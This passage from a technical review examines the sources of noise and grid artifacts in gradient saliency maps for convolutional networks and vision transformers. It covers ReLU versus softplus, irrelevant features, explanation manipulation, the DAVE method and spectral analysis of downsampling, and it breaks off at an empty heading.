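This argument depends on several assumptions. The kernel approximation comes from the theory of extremely wide networks. The proof considers a single training image and requires the two curves to cross. It also assumes that images are smooth, which excludes edges, and assumes without proof that the features a network learns are as smooth as the images. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that this last assumption may fail for an untrained network. The theorem therefore does not reliably predict what such a network's map should look like.

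To test the prediction, the researchers replaced ReLU with softplus,

softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)),

a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as the sharpness β grows. Its derivative rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. With β = 1, the middle three entries of the gradient in the five-pixel example shrink from ±1 to less than 0.01, because every unit there is close to half on. With β = 1,000 they are almost ±1 again.

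The researchers trained plain convolutional networks, without skip connections or batch normalization, from ten random seeds on each of four datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet) at two image sizes. Expected frequency rose with β on average on all four, though individual runs varied around the trend. In a separate comparison on Imagenette, the ReLU network scored 0.390 in the paper's units and a softplus network with β = 0.9 scored 0.202. The ten-seed plots show a smaller effect, well under a factor of two on every dataset.

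The researchers trained a new network for each activation, so the networks may also differ in what they learned. To limit this problem, they stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy for each dataset (60% for Imagenette, 70% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for Fashion-MNIST). Networks with equal accuracy can still learn different features, and these networks were far from fully trained. When the researchers removed the limit on Imagenette and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks ended with lower accuracy and the trend in the spectra was less clear. The experiment shows that the choice of activation affects the noise in the final map, but not how much of the effect comes directly from the kinks and how much from different learned weights.

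Some other results in the same paper do not fit the theory. In a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, the version with ReLU had a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239) than the version with GELU (0.248), a smooth activation common in transformers, although the theory predicts the opposite. Depth had little effect on the spectrum and skip connections slightly increased the high frequencies, whereas the shattering analysis might suggest that deep networks without skip connections would have the noisiest maps. The disagreement may be due to training, or to the difference between comparing inputs and comparing pixels. Batch normalization greatly increased the high frequencies, which fits better with Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that, in plain networks, it breaks long runs of inputs with the same units active into short ones.

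### Irrelevant features as another source of noise

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that researchers had built methods on the idea that discontinuous gradients cause the noise without testing it properly. In their view, maps are noisy because networks do not filter out irrelevant features. If a pattern in the background produces a positive pre-activation, ReLU lets it through, later layers carry it to the score, and the gradient at those pixels is not zero.

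One experiment tested whether a gradient map can highlight pixels that carry no information about the class. It replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 × 10 patch of random noise. A network trained on these images reached 73.1% test accuracy, compared with 74.6% for one trained on the originals. Its gradient maps were clearly nonzero inside the patch, even in the central 8 × 8 pixels, where the first layer's 3 × 3 kernels cover only the patch.

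The gradient may be correct here, although the researchers call such maps untruthful. The patch never changed during training, so training did not penalize sensitivity to it. The kernels that process the patch also detect useful edges elsewhere in the image. The test shows that a network can be sensitive to pixels that are useless for its task. It does not rule out kinks as a cause of speckle, and Kim and colleagues note that not all noise has to correspond to irrelevant features.

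In a second experiment, they outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and blanked out intermediate activations at random, either on the object or in the background. Blanking the object reduced the correct class's lead much more than blanking the background. Yet the network seemed to pass background features forward about as often as object features, though the researchers compared these only by eye.

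Both sources of noise can occur together, and neither is strictly necessary. A linear classifier with random weights has no kinks, yet its gradient map is pure noise, which is the same for every image. Noise from kinks should change when the image changes imperceptibly, as the derivatives did when Smilkov and colleagues shifted an image slightly. Speckle that stays in place under such changes is more likely to come from the weights or from features that the network passes forward.

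A researcher can also replace ReLU with softplus in a trained network without changing its weights. If the speckle fades while the predictions stay the same, kinks are the likely cause. The predictions need checking because softplus outputs about 0.69 for an input of zero when β = 1, and this offset can build up through the layers. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) uses a centred version of softplus whose output stays close to zero for that input.

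A more direct test would combine the two designs by training ReLU and softplus networks on images with the same noise patch. If the gradient inside the patch were equally strong and equally irregular in both, passing irrelevant features forward would be enough to explain the noise. If it were equally strong but much smoother in the softplus networks, the irrelevant features would explain why there is a gradient in the patch, and the kinks in ReLU would explain why it is irregular. Kim and colleagues used only ReLU networks in their patch experiments, so their results fit both possibilities. Their proposed method, which blocks the gradient at units with a low product of activation and gradient, assigned less attribution to the patch than the other methods did. This result also fits both explanations, because such blocking could remove speckle from either source.

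### Curvature and manipulated maps

The jumps also make it possible to change a map deliberately. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) searched for a small change to a photograph that would produce a chosen target map while keeping the network's output almost constant. They minimized the sum of two squared differences, one between the current and target maps and the other between the new and original outputs. This search needs second derivatives, which are zero for ReLU almost everywhere, so they used softplus during the search and tested the result on the original ReLU network.

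Manipulating the images to change their explanation maps worked for six explanation methods on VGG-16, with 100 images per method. The manipulated images looked almost the same as the originals and kept their classifications, but a picture of a dog could have the explanation map of a cat.

The explanation they offer is geometric. Consider all the images that receive the same score. They form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. In the two-pixel example, the surface f = 0.5 is a line with a corner at (0.5, 0.5), and the gradient swings round at the corner. For a network with softplus activations, the researchers proved that, under certain conditions,

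‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ βC·d(p, p₀),

where h is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance between two images along the surface, and C depends on the weights. A smaller β gives a tighter limit on how far the map can change. For ReLU, β is infinite and this inequality gives no limit at all. It is only an upper bound, however, so a large β permits large changes without guaranteeing them.

Based on this result, they proposed β-smoothing, which uses softplus only to compute the explanation. With β around 1, the maps of manipulated images largely returned to their original appearance. They proved that for a one-layer network, β-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and a particular noise distribution. In deeper networks, the two methods only produce similar-looking maps. Since the weights stay fixed, the recovery suggests that kinks were essential to the manipulation. But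 smoothing can also remove sharp learned responses, so not everything it removes from a map is an artifact.

Later work has supported the link between curvature and unstable maps, but has focused more on the weights than on the activation. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) extended the theory to ReLU networks with a bound that depends only on the weights. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with softplus, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a further penalty on curvature. When they added slight noise to the images, the correlation between the gradient maps before and after was 0.73, compared with 0.32 for a ReLU network without these measures. Each measure also helped on its own, and weight decay did so in networks that kept ReLU.

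*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* divides curvature by the size of the gradient so that a network does not appear smooth merely because its gradients are small. Its low-curvature networks had more stable gradients without losing training accuracy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) similarly derives that, for a model with a single activation function, the stability of the gradient map depends on the curvature of the activation and the size of the weights. Both also affect Integrated Gradients, so averaging along a path does not remove the instability.

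The training procedure matters even when the layers stay the same. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found that larger learning rates made gradient maps more stable in both ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Their proof that larger rates reduce curvature assumes a smooth loss, so the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental. They also question whether smoother activations would help vision transformers, which generally use GELU already.

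Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, reached a compatible result for a different surface, the boundary where two classes have equal scores. The training method affected the boundary's curvature considerably more than the architecture did, and training on images altered to fool the network made the boundary flatter. Their main comparison involved only two residual architectures, so it may understate the influence of design. Still, networks with identical layers can have very different curvature. A researcher who blames ReLU for the speckle in a particular map therefore needs measurements from that network, since using ReLU does not determine how strong the speckle will be.

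## Predicting patch patterns in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token, a step known as patch embedding, and processes the tokens in a series of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, in which every token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that the layer computes from the tokens. ViT-B/16, a standard model, divides a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches that are 16 pixels wide. It computes class scores from an extra class token, which collects information from the patches. Patch embedding determines the period of any patch grid in the input gradient, but the grid's strength also depends on the rest of the network.

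### One matrix for every patch

As Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) write in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, patch embedding flattens the pixel values of patch p into a row vector xₚ and computes

zₚ = xₚE + eₚ,

where zₚ is the token, E is a matrix of weights that all patches share, and eₚ is the position embedding, a vector that encodes the location of the patch. Each column of E is a filter the size of one patch, so the calculation is a convolution whose kernel size and stride are both 16 pixels. The 2 × 2 kernel with a stride of 2 in *Smooth Deep Saliency* is the same operation in miniature.

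Let hₚ be the derivative of the class score with respect to the token, or the token gradient. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient in the patch is

gₚ = hₚEᵀ.

The position embedding drops out of this step because it is a constant. The gradient in each patch is therefore a weighted sum of the same filters, and the weights are given by that patch's token gradient.

Suppose a row of pixels is split into patches of four, and each patch is embedded with the same single filter, (2, 1, 0, −1). If every token gradient is 1, the pixel gradient is 2, 1, 0, −1, 2, 1, 0, −1 and so on. Because this pattern repeats every four pixels, its power spectrum has peaks only at multiples of a quarter cycle per pixel. One sixth of the energy is at frequency zero, two thirds at a quarter cycle and one sixth at half a cycle, the highest possible frequency.

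The peaks come from the zeros that the backward pass inserts between token gradients. Inserting three zeros in each gap repeats the spectrum of the token gradients four times across the frequency range, and the filter then strengthens or weakens each copy. With the uniform filter (1, 1, 1, 1), only the peak at zero frequency would remain.

The pattern also depends on the token gradients. If they alternate between 1 and −1, the pixel gradient becomes 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, a smooth wave that repeats every eight pixels and has no energy at a quarter cycle per pixel. Its absolute values, 2, 1, 0, 1, still repeat every four pixels. A map of absolute values can therefore show a grid that is missing from the spectrum of the signed gradient.

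ViT-B/16 has 768 filters, and each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, so E is a square matrix. If E is invertible, any pattern of pixel gradients in a patch can come from some token gradient, so the architecture does not force the patches to look alike. The part that repeats exactly in every patch is the average of the 196 patches, which equals the average token gradient multiplied by Eᵀ. This part would hold about 1/196 of the energy, or 0.5%, if the token gradients were independent and had mean zero, and all of it if they were identical.

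In an untrained transformer, the token gradients are probably quite similar, because small random weights produce nearly equal attention weights and the class token therefore draws on every patch to about the same degree. The input gradient should then resemble a 16-pixel-wide tile of random noise repeated across the image. Training makes the attention weights less equal, which should weaken the repetition. It also changes E, so the tile's content, unlike its size, is partly learned.

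### Testing two claims about transformers

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) mapped the regions of a training image that influence a prediction on a test image. They differentiated an influence score instead of a class score, but this calculation also uses the same matrices in every patch. The maps from ViT-B/16 had a visible patchwise structure that the maps from two ResNets lacked. Bacha and George traced this structure to patch embedding and added that attributions often look uniform within each patch.

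Patch embedding explains why the structure follows the patches, but it does not make them uniform. In the example above, the gradient falls from 2 to −1 inside every patch. It would be uniform only if the mixture of filters were flat. The embedding also allows more than the one value per patch that Bacha and George suggest, since 768 token-gradient values can specify 768 pixel values. The patches more likely look uniform because the token gradients are much larger in some patches than in others, so whole patches appear bright or dark and the texture inside them is hard to see in a small figure. Bacha and George also combined the colour channels and averaged each map over 20 noisy copies of the image. This averaging changes the token gradients but not E, so it does not blur neighbouring pixels together. Enlarging a single patch of the unprocessed gradient would show whether it is uniform.

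Vision transformers do contain a strided layer, although they are sometimes thought not to. Dividing the image into non-overlapping patches and applying a linear projection to each amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16 in ViT-B/16, and no single layer of VGG-16 or ResNet50 downsamples as much. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) describe both steps in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, but they come close to the misunderstanding when they write that the original vision transformer works "without relying on convolutional downsampling". Their description does fit the rest of the network, because ViT-B/16 keeps its 14 × 14 grid of tokens to the end. The possible peaks are therefore at multiples of 14 cycles per image. The lack of further downsampling may be one reason why removing high frequencies helped a transformer less than convolutional networks in the tests by Muzellec and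 colleagues.

### How DAVE works

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) proposed *DAVE*, a method for removing patch grids and other artifacts from transformer maps. The method has three stages, then multiplies the result by the input.

The first stage splits the derivative of each layer. Wróbel and colleagues write a layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is a linear operation that depends on the input X, and B is a constant. The product rule gives

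DF = L(X) + (DL(X))X.

L(X) is the effective transformation. The other term, operator variation, measures how the operation would change if the input changed. DAVE keeps the effective transformation and discards the operator variation.

GELU, for example, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −1, the effective transformation is Φ(−1) = 0.16 and the variation is −0.24, so the true derivative is −0.08. DAVE uses 0.16, which has the opposite sign. For ReLU the split makes no difference, because the multiplier is constant at 0 or 1 except at x = 0, where it jumps.

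In an attention step, the effective transformation treats the attention weights as fixed. Software can do this by computing the weights from a copy of the input that passes no gradient back. The resulting map omits any effect a pixel has by shifting attention to another part of the image. Training shapes this effect, so the first stage removes learned structure along with instability.

The result also depends on how one writes the layer. The function x₁x₂ has gradient (2, 3) at the input (3, 2). If x₁ counts as the multiplier, the effective transformation is (0, 3); if x₂ does, it is (2, 0). So two networks that compute the same function can have different maps, which violates implementation invariance.

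The second stage averages over small changes to the image. DAVE rotates or shifts the photograph, computes the effective transformation, reverses the rotation or shift on the resulting map, and repeats. In symbols,

W_eq(X) = ∫ τ⁻¹(W(τ(X))) dν(τ),

where W is the effective transformation of the whole network, τ is a change to the image and ν is the distribution of such changes. Structure that follows the photograph lines up again after the reversal. A grid that stays in place ends up in a different position each time, so it tends to cancel.

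*Walrus* (2025), which describes a model for simulating fluids and other continuous media, proves a similar effect. Randomly shifting the input before a strided convolution and undoing the shift after a transposed convolution removes the aliased frequencies on average. The squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples. The proof covers linear layers, and the paper notes that nonlinearities and image borders complicate the result in practice.

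DAVE uses 50 samples, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to a tenth of the image, or about 22 pixels. If the shifts are uniform, even an unlimited number of them would leave 6 or 7% of the amplitude of a fixed wave with a 16-pixel period, although the rotations weaken it further. With 50 samples, chance alone typically leaves about 14% of the amplitude, or 2% of the energy. Wróbel and colleagues also flip half of the images from left to right, although their theory calls for small transformations. They prove that the averaging preserves structure that moves exactly with the image and that it does not amplify the rest, but they do not prove that the rest disappears.

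The last stage adds random noise to the images and averages over it, as SmoothGrad does. For ordinary transformers, DAVE replaces the image x with (1 − t)x + √(1 − (1 − t)²)·ε, where ε is standard normal noise and t lies between 0 and 0.5. At t = 0.5, the image has half its original contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, so some samples are far from the original. Because noise does not move the patches, this stage could not remove the patch grid by itself. SmoothGrad leaves conspicuous patch grids in the paper's example images.

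### Localization results

Wróbel and colleagues tested localization with the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG). They built 500 grids, each with four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 layout, and computed a map for each class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the cell with the photograph of that class, so a uniform map scores 25%. The table gives the results in percent. DeiT-B and DeiT-III-B have the same design as ViT-B/16 but were trained differently. DINO-B learned its features without labels, and the researchers added a linear classifier. AttnLRP and Chefer-LRP pass the class score back through the layers using rules designed for transformers.

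| Model | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Best rival | DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 32.67 | 34.27 | 58.40 (AttnLRP) | 60.19 |
| DeiT-B | 30.25 | 30.18 | 55.47 (Chefer-LRP) | 63.52 |
| DeiT-III-B | 30.01 | 31.48 | 53.84 (AttnLRP) | 65.76 |
| DINO-B | 33.28 | 33.13 | 49.99 (Chefer-LRP) | 51.33 |
| B-cos-ViT | 55.71 | 60.27 | 79.67 (built-in) | 84.00 |
| B-cos-ViT-C | 55.38 | 61.30 | 87.66 (built-in) | 88.43 |

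DAVE had the highest score on every model, but its lead varied from less than 1 point to almost 12. A second test measured the share of positive attribution inside a box around the object in a single photograph. DAVE scored 78.60% on ViT-B/16, behind Chefer-LRP at 80.82%, and led by 0.5 to 2.6 points on the other three ordinary transformers. These scores look high partly because the boxes are large. The average box covered 59% of the picture in the ImageNet images that Nishankar and colleagues used, so a uniform map would score roughly 59%.

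A higher GridPG score does not prove that a method has removed architectural artifacts. Suppose the attribution alternates between 3 and −1 in the correct cell and between 1 and −1 in the other three. Only positive values count, so the score is 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50%. Averaging neighbouring pixels gives 1 in the correct cell and 0 elsewhere, which raises the score to 100%. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports that smoothing the maps was enough to make gradient times input localize well. DAVE's averaging over rotations and shifts may help in the same way. A blurred version of gradient times input would have been a useful comparison, but the DAVE study does not include one.

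The B-cos models offer some evidence about which stage of DAVE matters. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* defines a B-cos unit's output as the usual weighted sum multiplied by a power of the cosine between input and weights, so the output is small unless the two align. The built-in explanation multiplies the layers' linear operations together and then multiplies the result by the pixel values, which is essentially what DAVE's first stage does. On B-cos-ViT, replacing gradient times input with the built-in explanation raised the score by 24 points, and DAVE added 4.3 more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from discarding operator variation, and a much smaller part from the averaging that targets the grid. Ordinary transformers may differ, and Wróbel and colleagues did not report scores for the separate stages.

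B-cos-ViT-C replaces the patch embedding with a convolutional stem, a short series of convolutions. (An appendix to the paper attributes the stem to B-cos-ViT instead, but the main text and B-cos-ViT's noisier built-in maps suggest that B-cos-ViT-C has it.) With the stem, the built-in explanation scored 8 points higher, and DAVE's gain over that explanation shrank from 4.3 to 0.8 points. Both results would be expected if the patch embedding caused some of the artifacts and left DAVE more to correct. But gradient times input scored almost the same with and without the stem, so the patch embedding cannot be the main reason for that method's poor localization. The two models also have different trained weights.

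### Fixed patterns and learned patterns

Shift averaging separates structure that follows the photograph from structure that stays in place, which is not the same as separating learned structure from architectural structure. An untrained convolutional network with a stride of 1 and no pooling shifts its gradient map along with the image, apart from effects at the borders. Averaging would therefore preserve the whole map, even though none of it is learned. Multiplying the map by the input could then add the outlines of objects, as it does for other methods.

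Conversely, a network can learn to depend on a fixed location. Bacha and George put a coloured square in the lower right corner of some training pictures of dogs. As the share of dog pictures with the square increased, a small convolutional network became more likely to classify a ship with the square as a dog. A transformer with position embeddings could learn to respond to the square only in that corner. A 22-pixel shift would move the square away from the position the network had learned, so averaging over such shifts would weaken the response even though it came entirely from the data.

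Wróbel and colleagues justify removing fixed patterns by arguing that a pattern common to all inputs does little to explain any one prediction. Removing them is reasonable when comparing predictions, but not when trying to find everything the network learned. They did not run DAVE on an untrained network or on one with randomized weights, so their results do not show how much of a DAVE map depends on training. Training a transformer on the images with coloured squares would test whether DAVE removes learned structure, since a good map should keep the square.

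### Similar patterns with other causes

Grad-CAM maps often contain square blocks that resemble a patch grid. Nishankar and colleagues examined these blocks in a benchmark of 13 explanation methods on eight networks. Three of the transformers, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, reduce the image to a 7 × 7 array by the last layer. Grad-CAM computes one value for each of the 49 positions and enlarges the result by a factor of 32, to 224 × 224 pixels. The edges of the blocks coincided with those of the 32-pixel cells. All three networks showed the blocks, although only Swin-B restricts attention to local windows that shift from layer to layer, so shifted windows are not needed to produce them. Gradient maps at full resolution did not contain the blocks, although those from Swin-B had a finer texture that appeared to line up with its windows.

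On ViT-B/16 the two patterns are easier to confuse. The tokens form a 14 × 14 array, so Grad-CAM enlarges its map by a factor of 16 in each dimension, and the blocks are exactly as wide as the patches. Plotting the map before enlargement distinguishes them, because a Grad-CAM map has only one value per token, whereas the input gradient can vary from pixel to pixel within a patch.

The coarse map can also make Grad-CAM look more precise than it is. On Swin-B, the proportion of images in which its brightest pixel fell inside the object's bounding box rounded to 1.00, but only 51% of the map's energy was inside the object's outline. The choice of layer is another complication. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that transformers have no obvious equivalent of a convolutional feature map, and that patch tokens and attention weights represent different information. When Nishankar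 and colleagues repeated their stability test on ViT-B/16 with a different implementation and target layer, the average change in the Grad-CAM map under slight noise fell from 1.94 to 0.27.

The tokens can also contain a regular pattern. Yang and colleagues found grid-like artifacts in the features (the token values in later layers) of several transformers and attributed them to position embeddings. When they gave DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, an input of zeros, its features had much the same pattern as when they gave it a photograph. A version trained without position embeddings had no such pattern. In a video, the artifacts stayed roughly in place while the scene changed. Features have one value per token in each channel, so their shortest possible alternating pattern repeats every two patches, or 32 pixels in ViT-B/16. The pattern from patch embedding repeats every 16 pixels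 and can have detail inside each patch.

These tests show that the pattern does not depend on the input, but they do not show that it is independent of training. Position embeddings are usually trained weights, and the zero-input test used a trained network. A feature pattern can enter a Grad-CAM map directly, because Grad-CAM sums the features. It affects the input gradient only indirectly, by changing how the later layers respond to each token.

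Yang and colleagues remove the pattern on a principle similar to DAVE's. They compare different crops and flips of an image to separate the features that follow the content from those tied to a position. This reduced a measure of dependence between features and patch coordinates from 0.44 to 0.22 for DINOv2 and from 0.34 to 0.06 for DeiT-III. When they trained a small network to make the same correction, segmentation improved in all six transformers they tested, but DeiT-III's accuracy at estimating depth fell slightly, from 72.16% to 71.36% on one measure. The correction may have removed some useful information, since position can be a clue to depth when, as is usual, the floor is at the bottom of the picture.

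## Measuring the pattern in trained and untrained networks

If a pattern comes from the layers alone, it should also appear in an untrained network. Muzellec and colleagues tested this for high frequencies by comparing the gradients of trained and untrained classifiers layer by layer. Most of the high-frequency content was there before training. Their evidence that max pooling causes it is weaker, particularly for one of the two networks.

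### The procedure

A researcher can repeat the measurement on another network as follows:

1. Choose about 1,000 images. For each one, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels and to the output of every layer. A single backward pass gives all of these.
2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each gradient map and record the amplitude at every frequency.
3. Average the amplitudes over the images.
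4. Average over all directions at each frequency, which leaves one curve per layer.
5. Fit a straight line to each curve and record its slope. A steep negative slope means that there is little high-frequency content.
6. Do the same with an untrained copy of the network.

It is better to average the amplitudes than the gradients, because waves of the same frequency often peak in different places in different images and would cancel. Waves in different channels of a hidden layer can also cancel, so it is safer to transform each channel separately.

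Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) proved in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the Fourier transform of the input gradient equals the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients, if the transform preserves total energy. The amplitude at 56 cycles therefore shows how strongly the output can respond to a faint 56-cycle wave added to the photograph.

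Their curves sum the power at each frequency, whereas those of Muzellec and colleagues average it, so the two sets are not directly comparable. About 63 Fourier coefficients lie 10 cycles from the centre of the spectrum, and about 630 lie 100 cycles from it. Summing therefore makes the curve for white noise rise tenfold between these two frequencies, while averaging over directions leaves it flat.

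An untrained copy may need preparation if it uses batch normalization. These layers normally use averages collected during training, and the default values they start with leave the activations almost unchanged. Passing a few batches of images through the network in training mode, without updating the weights, gives the layers realistic averages. Muzellec and colleagues do not mention this step.

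Using several random initializations is also better than using one. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* attributes the scatter in its spectra to the initial weights. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), who compared trained and untrained networks in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, trained most of their architectures from five initializations.

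### What the slope hides

The slope can fail to reveal a grid. Suppose a gradient map 224 pixels wide has an amplitude of 1 at every frequency, except for four coefficients at 56 cycles that have an amplitude of 100. A grid with a period of four pixels could produce such peaks. About 352 coefficients lie at that distance from the centre of the spectrum, so averaging over directions reduces the peak to about 2.1. If the line is fitted from 1 to 112 cycles, the peak is almost in the middle, so it raises the line but leaves the slope practically zero.

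The slope also depends on the overall size of the gradient, since doubling every entry doubles the slope. Godfrey and colleagues avoid this by dividing each curve by its total. Fitting the line to the logarithms of the amplitudes would work too. Muzellec and colleagues mention neither step in their definition of the slope, although trained and untrained networks can have gradients of very different sizes.

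Slopes of maps of different sizes are not comparable. The highest frequency is 14 cycles in a map 28 positions wide and 28 cycles in a map 56 positions wide. If the amplitude falls steadily from 1 at the lowest frequency to 0.5 at the highest in both maps, the slope is −0.036 per cycle in the smaller map and −0.018 in the larger one. The larger map appears to have more high-frequency content, even though the two curves have the same shape. Measuring frequency as a fraction of the highest frequency would remove this difference. Muzellec and colleagues instead advise readers to compare slopes only within a block, a group of layers whose maps have the same size.

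### Results for ResNet50V2 and VGG16

The experiment used two convolutional classifiers, ResNet50V2 and VGG16. Each had three versions: one trained on ImageNet, one untrained, and one with average pooling in place of the original downsampling.

In ResNet50V2, the gradient had no strong high-frequency pattern in the block closest to the output. A checkerboard appeared in both the trained and the untrained network after the gradient passed back through a downsampling step. It was much fainter with average pooling. The slope jumped towards zero between blocks and stayed roughly constant within them. The untrained network followed this profile closely, and the average-pooling network had lower slopes throughout. In their conference slides, Muzellec and colleagues describe the effect as cumulative over the model's depth and "not alleviated by training".

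The jumps alone are weak evidence. The gradient map doubles in width at each jump, which would bring a negative slope closer to zero even if the curve kept the same shape. Comparing different networks at the same layer is more reliable because their maps are the same size. At each layer, the untrained ResNet50V2 has about as much high-frequency content as the trained one, so training is not needed to produce this content.

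The results for VGG16 were similar, except that the trained network's slope fell between pooling layers, meaning that the convolutions there smoothed the gradient, and the untrained network's slope was slightly higher overall. Both differences make sense if training produces smoother kernels. A kernel with independent random weights does not smooth the gradient, because on average it responds equally to all frequencies. Training therefore affects the high-frequency content of VGG16's gradient, though much less than the pooling layers do. Skip connections may explain why ResNet50V2 did not show the same smoothing, since they carry part of the gradient past the convolutions.

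The full curves for VGG16 also show that the amplitude rose towards the highest frequencies after max pooling. After average pooling, there was less high-frequency content than after the convolutions.

### Is max pooling responsible?

Muzellec and colleagues concluded that max pooling is the primary source of the high-frequency noise. For ResNet50V2, this depends on what the layers labelled as max pooling actually do. The researchers use the names ResNet50V2 and MaxPooling2D, which are the names in Keras, a widely used deep learning library, so they probably used its version of the network. That version downsamples in five places, always with a stride of 2:

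| Position in the network | Width before and after | Main path | Skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 224 → 112 | 7 × 7 convolution | None |
| First pooling layer | 112 → 56 | 3 × 3 max pooling | None |
| End of second block | 56 → 28 | 3 × 3 convolution | 1 × 1 max pooling |
| End of third block | 28 → 14 | 3 × 3 convolution | 1 × 1 max pooling |
| End of fourth block | 14 → 7 | 3 × 3 convolution | 1 × 1 max pooling |

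A 1 × 1 window contains only one value, so the layer has no maximum to choose. Like a 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 2, it keeps every second position in each direction, and these positions are the same for every image. The three jumps between blocks therefore come from subsampling and strided convolutions. Only the 3 × 3 pooling layer near the input selects a maximum from several values.

The fifth block does not downsample, and only a global average follows it, which spreads the gradient evenly. This fits the absence of a strong pattern in the block closest to the output.

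VGG16 is a better test of max pooling because 2 × 2 max pooling is its only form of downsampling. Replacing it with average pooling, which keeps the map sizes the same, lowered the slope at the start of each block. The difference does not necessarily come from choosing the maximum, since always keeping the top left value in each window would also send the whole gradient to one position. The common factor in both networks is downsampling that distributes the gradient unevenly.

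The average-pooling version of ResNet50V2 cannot separate these causes, because Muzellec and colleagues replaced both the max pooling and the strided convolutions. They suspected that striding caused the remaining high-frequency content, which appears as an upturn at the end of the curves. Average pooling could also contribute, because with 2 × 2 windows it removes the highest frequency from the gradient but still passes 38% of the amplitude at three quarters of that frequency. If the first pooling layer kept its 3 × 3 windows, their uneven overlap would add a grid.

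Muzellec and colleagues write that they "substituted" average pooling, and they report neither retraining nor an accuracy for the modified networks. The networks probably kept the weights they had learned with the original layers. Keeping them has an advantage, because any difference in the gradient must then come from the new layers and their effect on which ReLUs are active. But the modified networks may no longer classify well, and the comparison does not show how much high-frequency content would remain in a network trained with average pooling from the start.

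### The stride test

In another test, Muzellec and colleagues set the max-pooling stride in a trained VGG16 to 1, 2 or 4. With a stride of 1, which does not downsample, each pooling layer added less high-frequency content. Strides of 2 and 4 gave similar results.

This supports the view that downsampling matters, but the strides also change the map sizes. With a stride of 4 in all five pooling layers, a 224-pixel image would shrink to a single position after the fourth. The three versions therefore have maps of different sizes at most layers, so their slopes are not directly comparable. The weights were also learned with a stride of 2, so later layers in the other two versions received features at a scale they were not trained on.

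The slope may not distinguish a stride of 2 from a stride of 4. In one dimension, the backward pass through plain subsampling repeats the spectrum of the incoming gradients. If the original curve falls with frequency, a stride of 2 produces a curve that falls and then rises as a mirror image, and a stride of 4 produces two such dips. A straight line fitted to either curve has a slope of zero. The symmetry is less exact in two dimensions, where the spectrum is averaged over directions, and with max pooling, which does not always send the gradient to the same position. Still, once a stride of 2 has brought the slope close to zero, it has little room to increase. The full curves would be more informative.

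### Other explanations and later work

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes a different architectural cause, the small size of convolution kernels. A filter that covers only a few pixels responds to a wide band of frequencies, which the paper argues biases networks towards learning high-frequency features. Its evidence comes from adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. This evidence is relevant to gradients because Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectrum of such perturbations closely resembles that of the input gradient.

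Small kernels cannot easily explain the jumps in VGG16, though. A small kernel can still smooth a signal, as (1, 2, 1)/4 does, and the trained convolutions between the pooling layers reduced the high-frequency content. Small kernels could still influence which features the network learns, and downsampling could add high frequencies in the backward pass.

*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) both repeat the pooling explanation, but they don't independently confirm it because they cite Muzellec and colleagues for it. The second also uses that group's filter to remove high frequencies from the gradient. A replication would need to measure the spectra again, preferably with several initializations and a separate test for each kind of downsampling layer.

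### Why equal spectra do not mean equal maps

The maps of a trained and an untrained network could have identical amplitude spectra but highlight different parts of an image. The procedure records the amplitude at each frequency and discards the phase, which describes where the peaks of each wave are. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have the same amplitude at every frequency and differ only in phase. Similarly, a patch of speckle on a dog has the same amplitude spectrum as an identical patch on the grass beside it, so a network that has learned to find the dog could have the same spectrum as one that has learned nothing.

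The close match in ResNet50V2 is therefore evidence about the texture of the gradient, but it does not show whether the location of the bright regions depends on training. Even for texture, the match is not very specific, because very different maps can have the same kind of spectrum. For example, a single bright pixel and white noise over the whole map both have flat spectra.

To check whether two networks share a grid, a researcher can square the gradients, average them over many images and take the two-dimensional transform. Averaging preserves a grid that stays in the same position and smooths out speckle that changes from image to image. In ResNet50V2, the subsampling in the skip connections should leave a clear grid. The pattern should be weaker in VGG16, because max pooling selects different positions in different images.

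### How the data affect the spectrum

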